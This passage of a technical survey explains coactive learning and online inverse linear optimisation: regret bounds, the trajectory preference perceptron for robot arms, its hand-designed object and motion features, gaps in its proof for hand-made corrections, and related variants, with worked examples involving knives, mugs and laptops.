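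For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere, the rate improves to O(log T/T), meaning at most a constant times log T/T. The algorithm also keeps a matrix of the directions in which users have corrected it, and takes smaller steps in directions it has already explored. The bound grows in proportion to the number of features, so it doesn't contradict the lower bound, where there are T features.

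The faster rate does not apply to ordinary regret, because its loss is proportional to the lost utility and so has no curvature. In simulations with noise-free feedback, ordinary regret still fell about as fast. With noisy feedback on web search, the advantage over the simpler convex algorithm disappeared.

### Faster learning with a fixed number of features

Researchers in optimisation have since found much better rates for a closely related problem, online inverse linear optimisation. In this problem, a learner sees a set of actions, recommends one, and observes which action an expert takes. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, compare the learner to a trainee doctor who sees which treatment a senior physician picks for each patient but seldom hears the reasons. If the actions are the features of trajectories, this is coactive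 learning, except that most of the optimisation papers assume the expert picks the *best* available action.

Papers in this literature give bounds on total regret, which must be divided by T to compare them with the coactive bounds. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) proved a bound of O(d ln T) on total regret for d features, so the average falls almost as fast as 1/T. Earlier methods had achieved this rate, but their computations slowed as the rounds went on.

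*Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, 2026) reaches the same rate with an algorithm very close to the preference perceptron. Both algorithms sum the differences between the user's choices and their own. Before scoring, Sakaue's algorithm also multiplies this sum by the inverse of a matrix built from all past corrections, which reduces the influence of directions in which the user has often corrected it.

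Later in 2026, new regret bounds removed the dependence on T. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave a fast algorithm whose total regret stays below a constant times d. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) lowered this to order √d in expectation, using a randomised method with no known practical limit on its running time. Gupta and colleagues then proved a bound of 13√d for a deterministic algorithm that runs in polynomial time, when the features and hidden weights have length at most 1. No learner can guarantee regret of lower order than √d. The proof of this limit resembles that of the coactive lower bound, with one new feature per round until all d are used up.

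Most of these results assume optimal choices, which looks like exactly the feedback that coactive learning was meant to avoid. But Gupta and colleagues point out that their argument needs less. In each round the expert's choice only has to be at least as good as the recommendation. Strictly α-informative feedback always meets this condition. The user's improvements then add up to less than 13√d·R‖w*‖, and each covers at least a fraction α of the gap to the best output. The total loss against the best outputs therefore stays below

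13√d·R‖w*‖/α

for any number of rounds. This is a large improvement on the perceptron's bound in the long run, though it applies to a different algorithm. With the two features of the knife example, the average after 100 rounds is at most 0.32 instead of 0.35, and after 10,000 rounds 0.003 instead of 0.035. After five rounds it is as uninformative as before, at about 6.4.

Poor corrections still increase the learner's loss. Sakaue and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the user always returns the same uninformative action. The learner learns nothing from this, and its loss against the best actions may grow by a fixed amount every round. When users may choose badly, these papers therefore usually measure regret against what the user chose.

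The difference between the two measures matters for users who accept a good-enough trajectory. A proposal returned unchanged is no worse than the original, so such a user meets Gupta and colleagues' condition in every round. The 13√d bound then holds relative to the trajectories the user returned, but those can stay worse than the best ones forever.

The newest bound depends explicitly on D, the total utility by which the user's choices fall short of the best. Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, shows that the learner's total loss relative to the user's choices is at most of order √d + d^(1/4)·√D, and the learner doesn't need to know D. Relative to the best actions, the bound is of order √d + D. If the user always accepts trajectory B when C is available, D grows by 0.20 every round, and the bound on average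 loss relative to the best actions no longer goes to zero. The slack term in the 2012 bound has the same effect.

### Low regret without the right weights

In their robot papers, Jain and colleagues write that the learned score "converges" to the user's hidden function. The theorem doesn't show this, because a robot can make perfect proposals with the wrong weights.

This already happens in the knife example. After one correction the robot shows the best trajectory and the user has nothing more to correct, so the weights stay at (0.4, −0.2) as long as the same three trajectories come up. The regret approaches zero, but the robot's weight for shortness is negative while the user's is positive, so someone reading the robot's weights would wrongly conclude that the user likes long detours.

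A different choice can expose the error. Suppose the planner next offers two trajectories with the same clearance, 0.5, but with shortness 0.3 and 0.7. The robot shows the longer one and loses 0.20. The user returns the shorter one, and the update of (0, 0.4) brings the weights to (0.4, 0.2). These are proportional to the hidden weights (1, 0.5), so the robot now ranks every set of trajectories as the user would.

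Even then it has not recovered the utility function. A user with hidden weights (2, 1) would have made the same two corrections. Sakaue notes that the user's choices give information only about the direction of the hidden weights, so a learner can't infer their scale. Recovering the direction requires choices that differ in enough ways to test every feature, and the regret theorem doesn't assume this. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) also distinguishes low regret from the usual goal of inverse optimisation, estimating the full hidden vector.

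Low regret may well be enough for someone who only wants good trajectories. The wrong weights matter when the robot moves to a new setting, where its choice of trajectory may depend on features whose weights it never had to get right. The theorem still covers the new setting, but it only bounds the average loss over all rounds, so many good earlier rounds can keep that average low even if the robot does badly there.

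### Tests on rankings and films

Shivaswamy and Joachims ran simulations on Yahoo! search data, in which each page's relevance to a query was rated from 0 to 4. They fitted weights to these ratings and treated the fitted weights as the hidden weights.

When the simulated users followed the hidden weights, the regret approached zero. In a harder test, the users looked at the top ten results and moved the five with the highest ratings to the top. This feedback was noisy because no linear score fits the ratings perfectly. The regret therefore levelled off above zero, as expected from the slack term. In the 2015 article, users who looked through 25 results instead of ten gave slightly worse feedback. Shivaswamy and Joachims attribute this to errors in the ratings, which have more influence when a user picks the top five from a longer list.

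They compared the perceptron with a ranking SVM, an established method that fits its weights to all the pairs of rankings collected so far. Refitting the SVM after every round would have taken too long, so they refitted it whenever the number of pairs had grown by 10%. With noisy feedback, the perceptron had lower regret over most of the run. It took about 30 minutes, while the SVM took about 20 hours. According to the 2011 preprint, inefficient reading and writing of data in Python took up most of those 30 minutes.

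The comparison of running times depends heavily on the setup. Each time the researchers refitted the SVM, they also had to choose one of its settings by repeated trial fits, so a different refitting schedule would have given a different ratio. In the film test of the 2015 article, the perceptron took 125 seconds per user and the SVM took 260. With noise-free feedback, the two methods had about the same regret on web search, but the perceptron had much lower regret on films.

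The film test used a million ratings by 6,040 people from the MovieLens website. Ratings from half of these people determined the list of features that described each film, and the other half served as simulated new users. In each of 1,500 rounds, the learner recommended a film and the simulated user answered with a better one. With noisy feedback, the user's film was rated one star higher than the recommendation. The perceptron again had lower regret than the SVM. In the noise-free version, moderately informative feedback reduced the regret substantially within tens of rounds.

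The 2015 article adds a comparison with a dueling bandit algorithm, which tries random changes to its weights and keeps those that users prefer. On web search, the perceptron needed fewer than 100 rounds to match what the bandit achieved in about 28,000, even though the researchers picked the bandit's settings in hindsight as the best of 25 combinations. This fits the argument that a learner needs much less exploration when users provide improvements.

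In both tests the features came from existing data, supplied by Yahoo! for the web pages and by other people's ratings for the films. A robot arm has no such source, so someone has to decide which properties of a trajectory and its surroundings the score should include.

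## Scoring a trajectory in its surroundings

For the robot arm, Jain and colleagues chose these properties by hand. Some of the preferences they had in mind concern pairs of objects, such as water and a laptop. Others concern the motion itself, such as whether the arm twists awkwardly or the mug shakes. Jain and colleagues therefore write the score as a sum of two parts:

s(x,y) = w_O·φ_O(x,y) + w_E·φ_E(x,y)

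The object part, φ_O, describes how the carried object passes other objects. The motion part, φ_E, describes the arm's posture, the carried object's movement and its distance from nearby surfaces. The learning algorithm joins the two parts into one long feature vector, so each correction updates both sets of weights and the regret proof still applies.

### Pairs of objects

To compute the object part, the program builds a graph whose nodes are the trajectory's waypoints and the objects in the scene. It connects a waypoint to an object if, at that waypoint, the carried object is above the other object or within a set distance of it. An object on the far side of the room has no connections, so it doesn't affect this part of the score.

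Each connection, or edge, has four features. Three are the components of the shortest distance between the two objects along two horizontal axes and the vertical one. The fourth is 1 if the other object is directly below the carried one and 0 otherwise.

The program combines these features with yes-or-no attributes of the two objects. In an example from Jain and colleagues, the attributes are heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic. They label a laptop as fragile and electronic, or (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), and a glass table as only fragile, or (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

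Each weight belongs to a pair of attributes, one of the carried object and one of the other object. Six attributes give 6 × 6 = 36 ordered pairs, and each pair has four weights, one per edge feature, for a total of 144. Because the pairs are ordered, the robot can learn to avoid carrying a heavy box above a glass table, which uses the heavy–fragile weights, and still allow carrying a glass vase above a heavy box, which uses the fragile–heavy weights.

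In symbols, the object part of the score is

s_O(x,y) = Σ_(j,k) Σ_(p,q) a_p b_kq (w_pq·φ_jk)

where the first sum runs over all edges between a waypoint j and an object k, and φ_jk holds the four features of that edge. The number a_p is 1 if the carried object has attribute p, and b_kq is 1 if object k has attribute q. Their product is 0 unless both attributes are present, so all other pairs drop out.

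Because the formula adds up edges, ten waypoints above a laptop count ten times as much as one. That is reasonable if the waypoints are evenly spaced in time. According to the formula, the results depend on how many waypoints a trajectory has, unless all the candidates have similar spacing. Jain and colleagues, however, told a reviewer that their algorithm and results don't depend on the number.

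### Moving a mug away from a laptop

Suppose all the weights are zero and the robot proposes to carry a mug of cold water over a laptop. Two waypoints lie 0.2 m directly above the laptop. Each edge has the features (0, 0, 0.2, 1), which sum to (0, 0, 0.4, 2) over the two edges. The user returns a trajectory that goes around the laptop, far enough away to have no edges, so its features are all zero.

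The update is therefore (0, 0, −0.4, −2), and it applies to every pairing of a mug attribute with a laptop attribute. The mug is liquid and the laptop is electronic and fragile, so the update applies to eight of the 144 weights, those for liquid–electronic and liquid–fragile.

These weights also affect how the robot carries water past other objects. The table shows the object part of the score for a path with two waypoints 0.2 m above each object. A path that goes around the object scores 0.

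| Object below the path | Attributes | Score after the laptop correction | Score after a second correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | fragile, electronic | −8.32 | −4.16 |
| Phone in a sturdy case | electronic | −4.16 | −4.16 |
| Small glass table | fragile | −4.16 | 0 |

The robot now avoids carrying water over the phone, although nobody has corrected it near a phone. This is the advantage of learning weights for attributes rather than for each object. But the robot also makes a detour around the glass table, which water wouldn't harm. If the user corrects this by returning a path over the table, the update adds (0, 0, 0.4, 2) to the liquid–fragile weights, which brings them back to zero. The robot still avoids carrying water over the laptop and the phone because of the liquid–electronic weights.

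Two corrections can separate the attributes here because the table is fragile but not electronic. If every fragile object in a kitchen were also electronic, the user's corrections would never show which attribute mattered.

The laptop correction also leaves a weight of −0.4 on height, because the rejected path had some height above the laptop and the detour had none. If every available path crosses a laptop, the robot will now prefer the lowest one, which the user did not ask for.

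### Knives and people

Keeping knives away from people is one of the main examples in the robot papers, but the papers don't explain how the graph represents a person. None of the six example attributes means "person". A caption in the later article by Jain and colleagues describes a knife as interacting with "nearby soft items and humans", which suggests that they treated people as objects with their own attributes.

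A person needs at least one attribute, because an object without any adds nothing to the object part of the score. If the person counts as fragile, the sharp–fragile weights apply, and a correction that moves a knife away from a vase also makes the robot more careful around people. But the robot then can't learn to be stricter about people than about vases. A separate attribute for people would solve that, but it would add four weights for sharp objects, which the user would have to teach through corrections near people.

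Another example is easier to represent. Without training, the robot planned to carry a bowl of water over a person, and after six corrections it went around them. The feature for "directly below" captures exactly what was wrong with the first path. A knife more often passes beside a person, so the robot has to rely on the distances.

The published formula handles these distances oddly. Suppose edges exist up to 0.5 m and three paths each have at most one waypoint near the person. The first passes at 0.1 m, the second passes at 0.4 m, and the third stays out of range. If the distance weight is w, they score 0.1w, 0.4w and 0. A cautious person would prefer the third path, then the second, then the first, but no value of w gives that order. A positive w ranks the third path last, and a negative w ranks the first above the second.

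A fifth feature that equals 1 on every edge would fix this, because its weight could act as a constant penalty for being in range. Jain and colleagues don't discuss the problem, and their program may have measured distance differently. The motion part of the score can also compensate, since it includes horizontal distances to surrounding surfaces with no cut-off.

The direction of the blade is harder to represent. In a checkout example from Jain and colleagues, the user stops Baxter, takes hold of its wrist, moves the knife away from a person and rotates it. The score has features for the knife's distance and tilt, but none for which way the blade points relative to the person. A robot could therefore learn from this correction to keep the knife at a distance but still point it at the cashier.

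### Posture, shaking and clearance

The motion part has 75 features. Most of them describe one third of the trajectory at a time.

| What the features describe | Per third | Whole trajectory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm configuration | 9 | 0 | 27 |
| Carried object's orientation and oscillation | 9 | 1 | 28 |
| Distances to surfaces and to the goal | 4 | 8 | 20 |

A reviewer asked why three parts should be enough. Jain and colleagues answered that a trajectory begins and ends with an interaction with the environment, which can be critical in tasks such as pouring or placing, and that other choices were possible. Some division is needed because an object that starts and ends on a table has a minimum distance of zero from it, whatever happens in between. The minimum over the middle third alone shows whether the robot lifted the object clear. Similarly, a bottle should tilt when the robot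 pours, but not on the way to the cup.

The 27 arm features detect contorted postures. The program describes the positions of the elbow and wrist relative to the shoulder by their distance outwards, angle around the vertical axis and height. For each third of the trajectory, it records the largest and smallest values of these coordinates. Jain and colleagues count six such features, although separate values for the elbow and wrist would make twelve. Three more features record the elbow's position when the hand is furthest out, furthest around and highest, because joints can lock at the limits of the arm's reach. Jain and colleagues add that people like to anticipate a robot's movements, so posture also matters even when the hand is in the right place.

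The 28 features for the carried object cover tilting and shaking. For each third of the trajectory, the program finds the largest tilt away from the object's final orientation and stores its cosine, which is 1 for no tilt and 0 for a tilt of 90 degrees. Another feature gives the largest tilt over the whole trajectory. A robot needs this kind of feature when it carries a full coffee cup, where any large tilt is bad, or a bowl partly full of fruit, where some tilt is acceptable.

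The program computes a spectrogram to measure how smooth the motion is, because tilt and distance aren't enough. A mug that rises steadily and one that bobs up and down on the way can reach the same maximum height and end in the same place. The spectrogram shows how strongly a signal varies at each frequency during each short stretch of time. A steady rise is slow, so it appears mainly at low frequencies, while rapid changes such as tremors and jerks add power at high frequencies.

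The program does this for the object's movement along three axes and for its tilt. It then averages the power at low and high frequencies separately, which gives eight features for each third of the trajectory. A negative weight on the high-frequency features gives smoother motion a higher score.

The remaining 20 features describe clearance. For each third of the trajectory, they give the smallest height above the nearest surface below, the smallest horizontal distance to surrounding surfaces, and the smallest distances to the table and to the goal. Two more average the horizontal and vertical distances over all the waypoints. The last six come from a spectrogram of the object's height above whatever is beneath it. This height changes abruptly if the object just grazes the edge of a table, and more gradually if it goes up and over the edge.

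None of these 75 features depends on the attributes of the carried object. If a user teaches the robot to keep a mug of water upright, the same weights will make it keep a box of cereal upright. The preference for carrying eggs low has the same problem, because height above a surface belongs to the motion part. The object part doesn't solve this if the surface is a plain wooden counter with none of the six attributes.

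Jain and colleagues avoid some of this conflict by modelling the score separately for each task. With a single set of weights, a robot would have to compromise between tasks or relearn the weights whenever it switched from carrying the mug to carrying the cereal. Multiplying the tilt and height features by the carried object's attributes, as the object part does with its distances, would remove the conflict but require many more weights.

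### How much each group contributes

Jain and colleagues tested the groups of features by training the robot with one group at a time. They measured the results by nDCG@1, an expert's rating of the robot's top-ranked trajectory divided by the best rating available. The table gives averages over 20 rounds of feedback, with the robot learning each task from scratch.

| Features used | Checkout tasks | Household tasks |
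|---|---|---|
| Pairs of objects | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Arm configuration | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Carried object's orientation and oscillation | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Distances to surfaces and to the goal | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| All | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Using all the features works best in both settings. But the features for the carried object's orientation and oscillation alone come within 0.03 of the full set at the checkout and 0.04 in the household, so the other three groups add little to the average.

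They add more where the surroundings matter. In household tasks that mainly concern the carried object, such as pouring, the full set raises the result only from 0.92 to 0.93. In tasks involving other objects, such as a laptop near the water, the result rises from 0.80 to 0.85, and in tasks with a person nearby, from 0.71 to 0.78.

The features for pairs of objects do surprisingly badly alone on household tasks. Their average of 0.55 excludes the tasks that mainly concern the carried object, but they are still the weakest group on the remaining tasks. Jain and colleagues explain that a robot with only these features can learn to keep water away from a laptop, but might still carry the water jerkily or with a contorted arm.

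Testing each group alone doesn't show how much it contributes to the full set. Measuring that would require removing one group at a time. Attributes also have little chance to help in this experiment, because the robot starts every task from scratch. Their main benefit is that a correction made near a laptop carries over to a phone in a later task.

Saxena, Jain and colleagues (2014) tested the attributes more directly in *RoboBrain*, which describes a shared database of knowledge for robots. They ran the same learning algorithm with no attributes, with attributes from the general knowledge base OpenCyc, and with attributes that RoboBrain had combined from several internet sources. The robot ranked trajectories best with the RoboBrain attributes, which covered more objects and properties than OpenCyc alone. So the attributes do seem to help, and missing labels make the rankings worse.

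### Objections to the features

The NIPS reviewers liked the learning method better than the features. One wrote that the features took a great deal of manual effort to design, but acknowledged that object properties are hard to obtain automatically. Another found the features "relatively arbitrary", doubted that they would work on other robots, and asked why they didn't include manipulability, a measure of how freely an arm can move from a given posture.

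Jain and colleagues replied that they had since trained Baxter on checkout tasks with the same algorithm and features they had used on the PR2, and that they would consider adding manipulability. The reviewer accepted that the approach could generalise to similar manipulators, but was still concerned about how they had chosen the features.

That verdict seems fair. The two robots have similar arms, so the second was an easy test for the 27 arm features. The other 48 motion features and the object part don't refer to the arm, so they should transfer more easily. But success on a second robot doesn't show that the features were well chosen, since a different list might have done better on both.

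The expert who rated 2,100 household trajectories had not seen the features, yet the robot still learned to rank trajectories much as the expert did. This is some evidence that the features weren't simply designed to fit the test. When the features leave out something a user cares about, such as the direction of a blade, the omission adds slack that more corrections of the same kind won't remove.

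The same reviewer who objected to the manual effort pointed out that the method assumes perfect knowledge of the environment and of every object in it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They wanted to relax the assumption that feedback is close to optimal, so they gave complete knowledge of the scene to both their own algorithm and those they compared it with. They suggest that in practice, software that labels objects in camera data could supply the objects' attributes.

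The researchers entered the attributes by hand for the experiments. Saxena, Jain and colleagues later called this very challenging and time-consuming, because there are many objects, each with many attributes. Looking attributes up in a database saves that work, but the robot still has to recognise the object and know where it is. If it mistakes a laptop for a book, the liquid–electronic weights won't apply, however well the user has taught them.

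Their later article leaves uncertainty about objects' positions and attributes to future work and notes that this uncertainty would change the theoretical guarantees. Jain's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Natural Human Interactions for Assistive Robots* (2016), also lists uncertainty in perception as a problem it doesn't address.

Newer systems can build much of this description from camera images. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made a three-dimensional map of labelled objects from colour and depth images. They asked a large language model how carrying a given item near each object could be unsafe. The answers can include any of twelve spatial relations, such as "above", "under" and "around". They also cover whether the robot should be cautious near the object and whether it may rotate the item. For a cup of water and a laptop, the rules are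 to keep the cup out of the space above the laptop, approach the laptop carefully and hold the cup upright. A dry sponge may pass over the laptop. A safety filter changes the robot's commands when they would break a rule.

This removes the need to enter attributes by hand, and the rule about rotation depends on the carried object, unlike the Cornell tilt features. But the rules come from general knowledge about cups and laptops, and the system has no step for a user to correct a trajectory. It can keep water from passing over a laptop, but it does not learn how much further away a particular user wants the cup.

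## How users improve a trajectory, and when the proof still applies

A robot can learn how far from a laptop a particular user wants the cup only if that user corrects it. Jain and colleagues learn weights from these corrections with the trajectory preference perceptron (TPP), which applies the preference perceptron to sampled trajectories. In each round, the robot generates a set of trajectories with a randomised planner and sorts them by their current scores. It shows the user the top one or the top few, then applies the usual update to both parts of its weights based on the user's correction.

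Early proposals can be far from what the user wants, so the robot doesn't immediately carry them out near people. Users first watch them in a simulator, then decide how to correct them.

The regret proof assumes that the learner shows the highest-scoring of all possible outputs. A search engine can find this output by scoring and sorting every page, but TPP finds only the highest-scoring trajectory among those it has sampled.

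Repeated runs of the planner often return near-copies of one path, which leaves the user little to choose from. Jain and colleagues therefore add obstacles to the scene to force the planner onto other routes, placing some on waypoints of trajectories it has already found. They also randomly vary how strongly the planner's tree grows towards the goal. The learned weights don't affect which paths the planner produces, so the robot can only choose among those paths, however well a user has taught it.

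### Three ways to correct the robot

In re-ranking, the user watches the trajectories on a touch screen in order of score and clicks the first one that is better than the top-ranked one. In one example, the robot ranks three ways of moving a carton of eggs, and the user clicks the second. The robot learns from the click that one whole trajectory is better than another, but not why, so an accidental difference such as a lower elbow also changes the weights. A user who clicks the third trajectory also implies that the second was no better than the first, but TPP does not use this information.

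Zero-G feedback lets the user change a trajectory directly. When someone grips Baxter's wrist, the robot's motors cancel the arm's weight, as in kinesthetic teaching. If the robot plans to carry a knife close to some flowers, the user can move the waypoint nearest the flowers farther away. The other waypoints stay in place, so the difference in features mostly comes from the part of the path that was wrong. The user also sets the arm's whole posture at that waypoint, and can choose a posture that no trajectory in the list contains.

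The PR2's hardware doesn't allow zero-G feedback, so its users drag a waypoint on a screen instead, which gives the learner the same kind of information. But Jain and colleagues observed that users found it harder to set joint angles in a simulator than to move a real arm.

Re-ranking fails when every trajectory in the list is bad and the robot has already put them in the right order. The user can't click on anything better, so the weights don't change. Moving a waypoint solves this, because the user can make a good trajectory that the planner missed. Jain and colleagues also recommend zero-G feedback for getting a new robot started and for fixing small errors in an otherwise fine trajectory.

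However, when a user moves a waypoint, TPP updates only its weights. It samples new candidates in every round, so the next set includes a trajectory like the user's only if the planner finds one.

### When the returned trajectory already scores higher

The first step of the regret proof limits the length of the weight vector. It requires the returned trajectory to score no higher than the robot's proposal. Re-ranking guarantees this because both trajectories come from the same sorted list, and the proposal is at the top. This holds even if the list is a small, poor sample.

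A trajectory that the user makes by hand is not on the list, and it may already score higher than everything the planner found. The proof by Jain and colleagues still assumes that the inequality holds in every round, whatever the interface. As written, the proof covers re-ranking but not the two ways of moving a waypoint.

One problem is that the update can change the weights even when they already rank the proposed and improved trajectories correctly, as the knife example shows. After one correction the weights were (0.4, −0.2), and trajectories A, B and C scored −0.14, 0.06 and 0.30. Suppose the planner's next sample contains A and B but not C. The robot shows B, and the user moves the arm until the trajectory is C. C scores 0.24 higher than B, so the robot would have shown C if the planner had found it. The update still adds (0.4, −0.4) to the weights, bringing them to (0.8, −0.6).

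The update made the weights worse. The angle between them and the user's hidden weights (1, 0.5) grew from 53 to 63 degrees, and their length grew from 0.45 to 1.00. The user would now have to make two corrections instead of one to teach the robot to prefer the shorter of two paths with equal clearance.

### How much excess the proof tolerates

Call the returned trajectory's score minus the proposal's score the excess. It equals wₜ·δₜ, where δₜ is the update, and the original proof needs it to be zero or negative. If it is at most ε in every round, expanding the square as before gives

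‖wₜ₊₁‖² ≤ ‖wₜ‖² + 2ε + 4R²

The weights start at zero, so after T rounds their squared length is at most (4R² + 2ε)T. The rest of the proof doesn't change, and the bound becomes

REG_T ≤ (1/αT) Σₜ ξₜ + √(4R² + 2ε) ‖w*‖/(α√T)

The regret due to learning still falls as 1/√T. With the knife example's excess of 0.24, this term is only 6% larger than before.

Single rounds may exceed ε as long as the average doesn't, because the proof uses only the sum of the excesses. *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces* (Dragone, Teso and Passerini, 2017) uses a bound of this form for users who pick the best of several configurations, such as travel plans. Its algorithm may show configurations other than the one with the highest score, so the user's choice can easily have positive excess. The limit on the average expected excess, written β, can be negative when users' choices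 tend to contradict the current weights, and the bound is then tighter. The paper adapts this condition from *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation*, whose algorithm deliberately alters rankings before showing them. For a robot, re-ranking rounds, where the excess is never positive, can offset some zero-G rounds where it is positive.

A constant ε is a stronger assumption than it looks, because scores grow with the weights. If the planner keeps missing good trajectories by the same difference in features, the excess grows too. Suppose it can be as large as c‖wₜ‖ for some constant c. Then

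‖wₜ₊₁‖² ≤ ‖wₜ‖² + 2c‖wₜ‖ + 4R²

The length of the weight vector can then grow by about c per round, in proportion to T instead of √T. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the average improvement only to about c‖w*‖, which doesn't shrink with more rounds. The proof would still work if the planner improved steadily, with c falling as 1/√t, but nothing in TPP ensures this.

The regret itself can also stop falling. Suppose the weights start again at zero, and the planner offers A and B in every round while the user always returns C. The robot shows A once and B from then on, losing 0.20 each time. After ten rounds the weights are (4.4, −4.2). If the robot must then choose between the two paths with equal clearance, the user has to correct it 11 times before it prefers the shorter one.

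Raman, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Learning to Diversify from Implicit Feedback*, ran into the same difficulty with news recommendations. A second article about the European debt crisis is worth less to a reader than the first, so the learner has to score whole sets of articles, and it builds each set greedily, one article at a time. This guarantees about 63% of the highest possible score. The excess can therefore grow with the weights, and the regret bound contains a term that never shrinks:

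√(2β) R‖w*‖/α

In the paper's notation, 1/(1 + β) is the guaranteed fraction of the highest score. At 63%, β is about 0.58 and the term is 1.08R‖w*‖/α. No round can lose more than 2R‖w*‖, so if α is below about 0.54, the bound doesn't rule out the worst possible loss in every round.

In simulations, the algorithm did much better than that. Each simulated reader had five interests and wanted one article on each. The top five articles covered little more than one interest at first, but more than three after about 30 rounds. Raman and colleagues note that greedy selection usually gets much closer to the best score than it is guaranteed to. A planner whose trajectories fall just short of the best might likewise do little harm, though Jain and colleagues don't report how often zero-G corrections had positive excess.

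A simple safeguard would be to skip the update whenever the returned trajectory already scores higher than the proposal. The original limit on the length of the weight vector would then hold again, but the proof would cover only the rounds with updates. In the skipped rounds, the planner has missed a higher-scoring trajectory, so it needs a better search. Jain and colleagues mention that the learned score could guide planners that optimise a trajectory directly, which would make such rounds rarer.

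### The best sampled trajectory and the best possible one

Write yₜˢ for the trajectory in the robot's sample that the user would like best. The loss in a round is then the sum of two gaps:

U(xₜ,yₜ*) − U(xₜ,yₜ) = [U(xₜ,yₜ*) − U(xₜ,yₜˢ)] + [U(xₜ,yₜˢ) − U(xₜ,yₜ)]

The first bracket is the planner's gap, the utility lost because the planner didn't find the best possible trajectory. The second is the learner's gap, the utility lost because the weights ranked the sampled trajectories wrongly. In the repeated example with A and B, the learner's gap is zero from the second round on, while the planner's gap stays at 0.20.

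With re-ranking, the theorem applies to the learner's gap if the sample is treated as the full set of options. If each click closes at least a fraction α of the distance to the best trajectory in the sample, the learner's average gap shrinks towards zero at the usual rate, however poor the samples are.

Jain and colleagues define regret against the best possible trajectory, so their bound must also include the planner's gap, which enters as slack. A click that closes a fraction α of the learner's gap falls short of the full condition by α times the planner's gap. The bound divides slack by α, so it rises by exactly the planner's average gap, which more clicks do not reduce.

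Larger and more varied samples are more likely to contain a good trajectory. If 2% of the planner's trajectories are good and the draws are independent, a sample of 50 contains at least one good trajectory 64% of the time, and a sample of 200 does 98% of the time. Good trajectories are rarer in narrow spaces, where people also care most about how the arm moves.

The nDCG@1 measure from the Cornell experiments can't show whether the planner failed to propose good trajectories. It compares the robot's top trajectory only with the other candidates, so a robot gets a perfect score for choosing the best of a bad set.

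### Three versions of re-ranking

Jain and colleagues tested how much the choice of candidates matters by training the robot on checkout tasks with three versions of re-ranking. In the first, the user goes down the ranked list and clicks the first trajectory that is better than the top one. In the second, the user watches the top five and clicks the best. In the third, the user clicks the best of five random trajectories. This version represents situations where finding the highest-scoring trajectory would take too long.

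The robot learned in all three cases, but it needed more rounds to reach a given quality with random candidates than with either of the first two versions. Jain and colleagues attribute the slower learning to the random version's lower α.

The best of five random trajectories is, on average, better than five sixths of the trajectories the planner produces. Choosing it gives an untrained robot useful feedback, but random options don't get better as the robot learns. The robot's five top-scoring trajectories do, so a user choosing among them can soon point out differences between good trajectories. The proof's condition can also hold when the five are random, provided the robot treats the highest-scoring one as its proposal. The learner's gap is then measured against the best of those five, which is a much lower standard than the best of a large sample.

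Counting rounds favours the second version, because the user has to watch all five trajectories in each round, whereas in the first version the user may be able to stop after two. Comparing the versions by viewing time could therefore give a different result.

### Users who make only small improvements

The α-informative condition is hard to meet for a user who only nudges one waypoint at a time, because if the robot's trajectory is very bad, a nudge may close almost none of the gap to the best trajectory. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) replaces the condition with one that suits such users, and bounds the user's effort instead of the regret.

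One of their examples is the travelling salesperson problem, where the goal is to find the best tour through a set of points. This is intractable in general, so the solver proposes a tour that no single small change can improve under its current weights. An expert then makes small changes one at a time, each raising the true utility by at least a fixed amount κ, and stops when no such change is left. The number of changes in round t is the effort Cₜ. The learner updates its weights once per round, away from its own tour and toward the expert's final one.

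The proof needs little modification. An expert who makes Cₜ changes raises the utility by at least κCₜ. If M is the number of rounds in which the expert changed anything, the earlier steps give

κ Σₜ Cₜ ≤ w*·w_{T+1} ≤ 2R‖w*‖√M

Since M is at most T, the average effort is at most 2R‖w*‖/(κ√T), which is the bound that Goetschalckx and colleagues state for the preference perceptron. Keeping M in the inequality gives a stronger result. Each of those M rounds includes at least one change, so M is no larger than the total effort, and therefore

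Σₜ Cₜ ≤ 4R²‖w*‖²/κ²

The total effort stays below a constant however large T grows, so the average falls as 1/T. Goetschalckx and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for a cost-sensitive version of the algorithm, which multiplies each update by Cₜ. In that version, even the sum of the squared efforts is limited. For the knife example with κ = 0.1, the limit is 450 changes.

This proof also requires the expert's solution to score lower than the learner's. Goetschalckx and colleagues assume this and explain how to satisfy it. The learner goes back through the expert's changes and uses the last solution that didn't score higher than its own. Such a solution always exists because the first small change can't raise the score of a locally optimal proposal. The bound then limits how many rounds need any correction, since the expert may have made further changes after that solution.

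Baxter could do something similar with the positions its arm passes through while the user moves it. But a sampled trajectory is usually not locally optimal, so even the first small movement could raise its score. Locally optimizing the top trajectory under the current weights before showing it would remove this problem.

A user may make little effort to correct a trajectory even when it is bad. Suppose the arm passes to the left of a vase and the user would much prefer that it pass on the right. Moving any one waypoint to the right sends the arm into the vase, so no small change helps, and the user gives up. The regret can then be large even though the effort is zero. Re-ranking works better here, as long as the planner has sampled a path to the right of the vase.

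Goetschalckx and colleagues tested their algorithms with simulated experts. The cost-sensitive version needed the least effort in a path-finding task and on ordinary tours. The original perceptron did better on the Yahoo! search data, probably because the first few rounds took a lot of effort, which led the cost-sensitive version to make large updates that slowed later fine-tuning. When they capped the expert's effort at 5 to 15 changes per round, the cost-sensitive version did almost as well as the original.

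### Labels from an online crowd

Re-ranking and waypoint correction both require a person to spend time with one robot on one task. In *PlanIt*, Jain, Das and colleagues (2014) collected simpler feedback from many more scenes. Website users watched short videos of a simulated PR2 driving through bedrooms and living rooms where people were walking, working or watching television. They marked stretches of each video as good, neutral or bad. The dataset contains 2,500 trajectories in 122 rooms.

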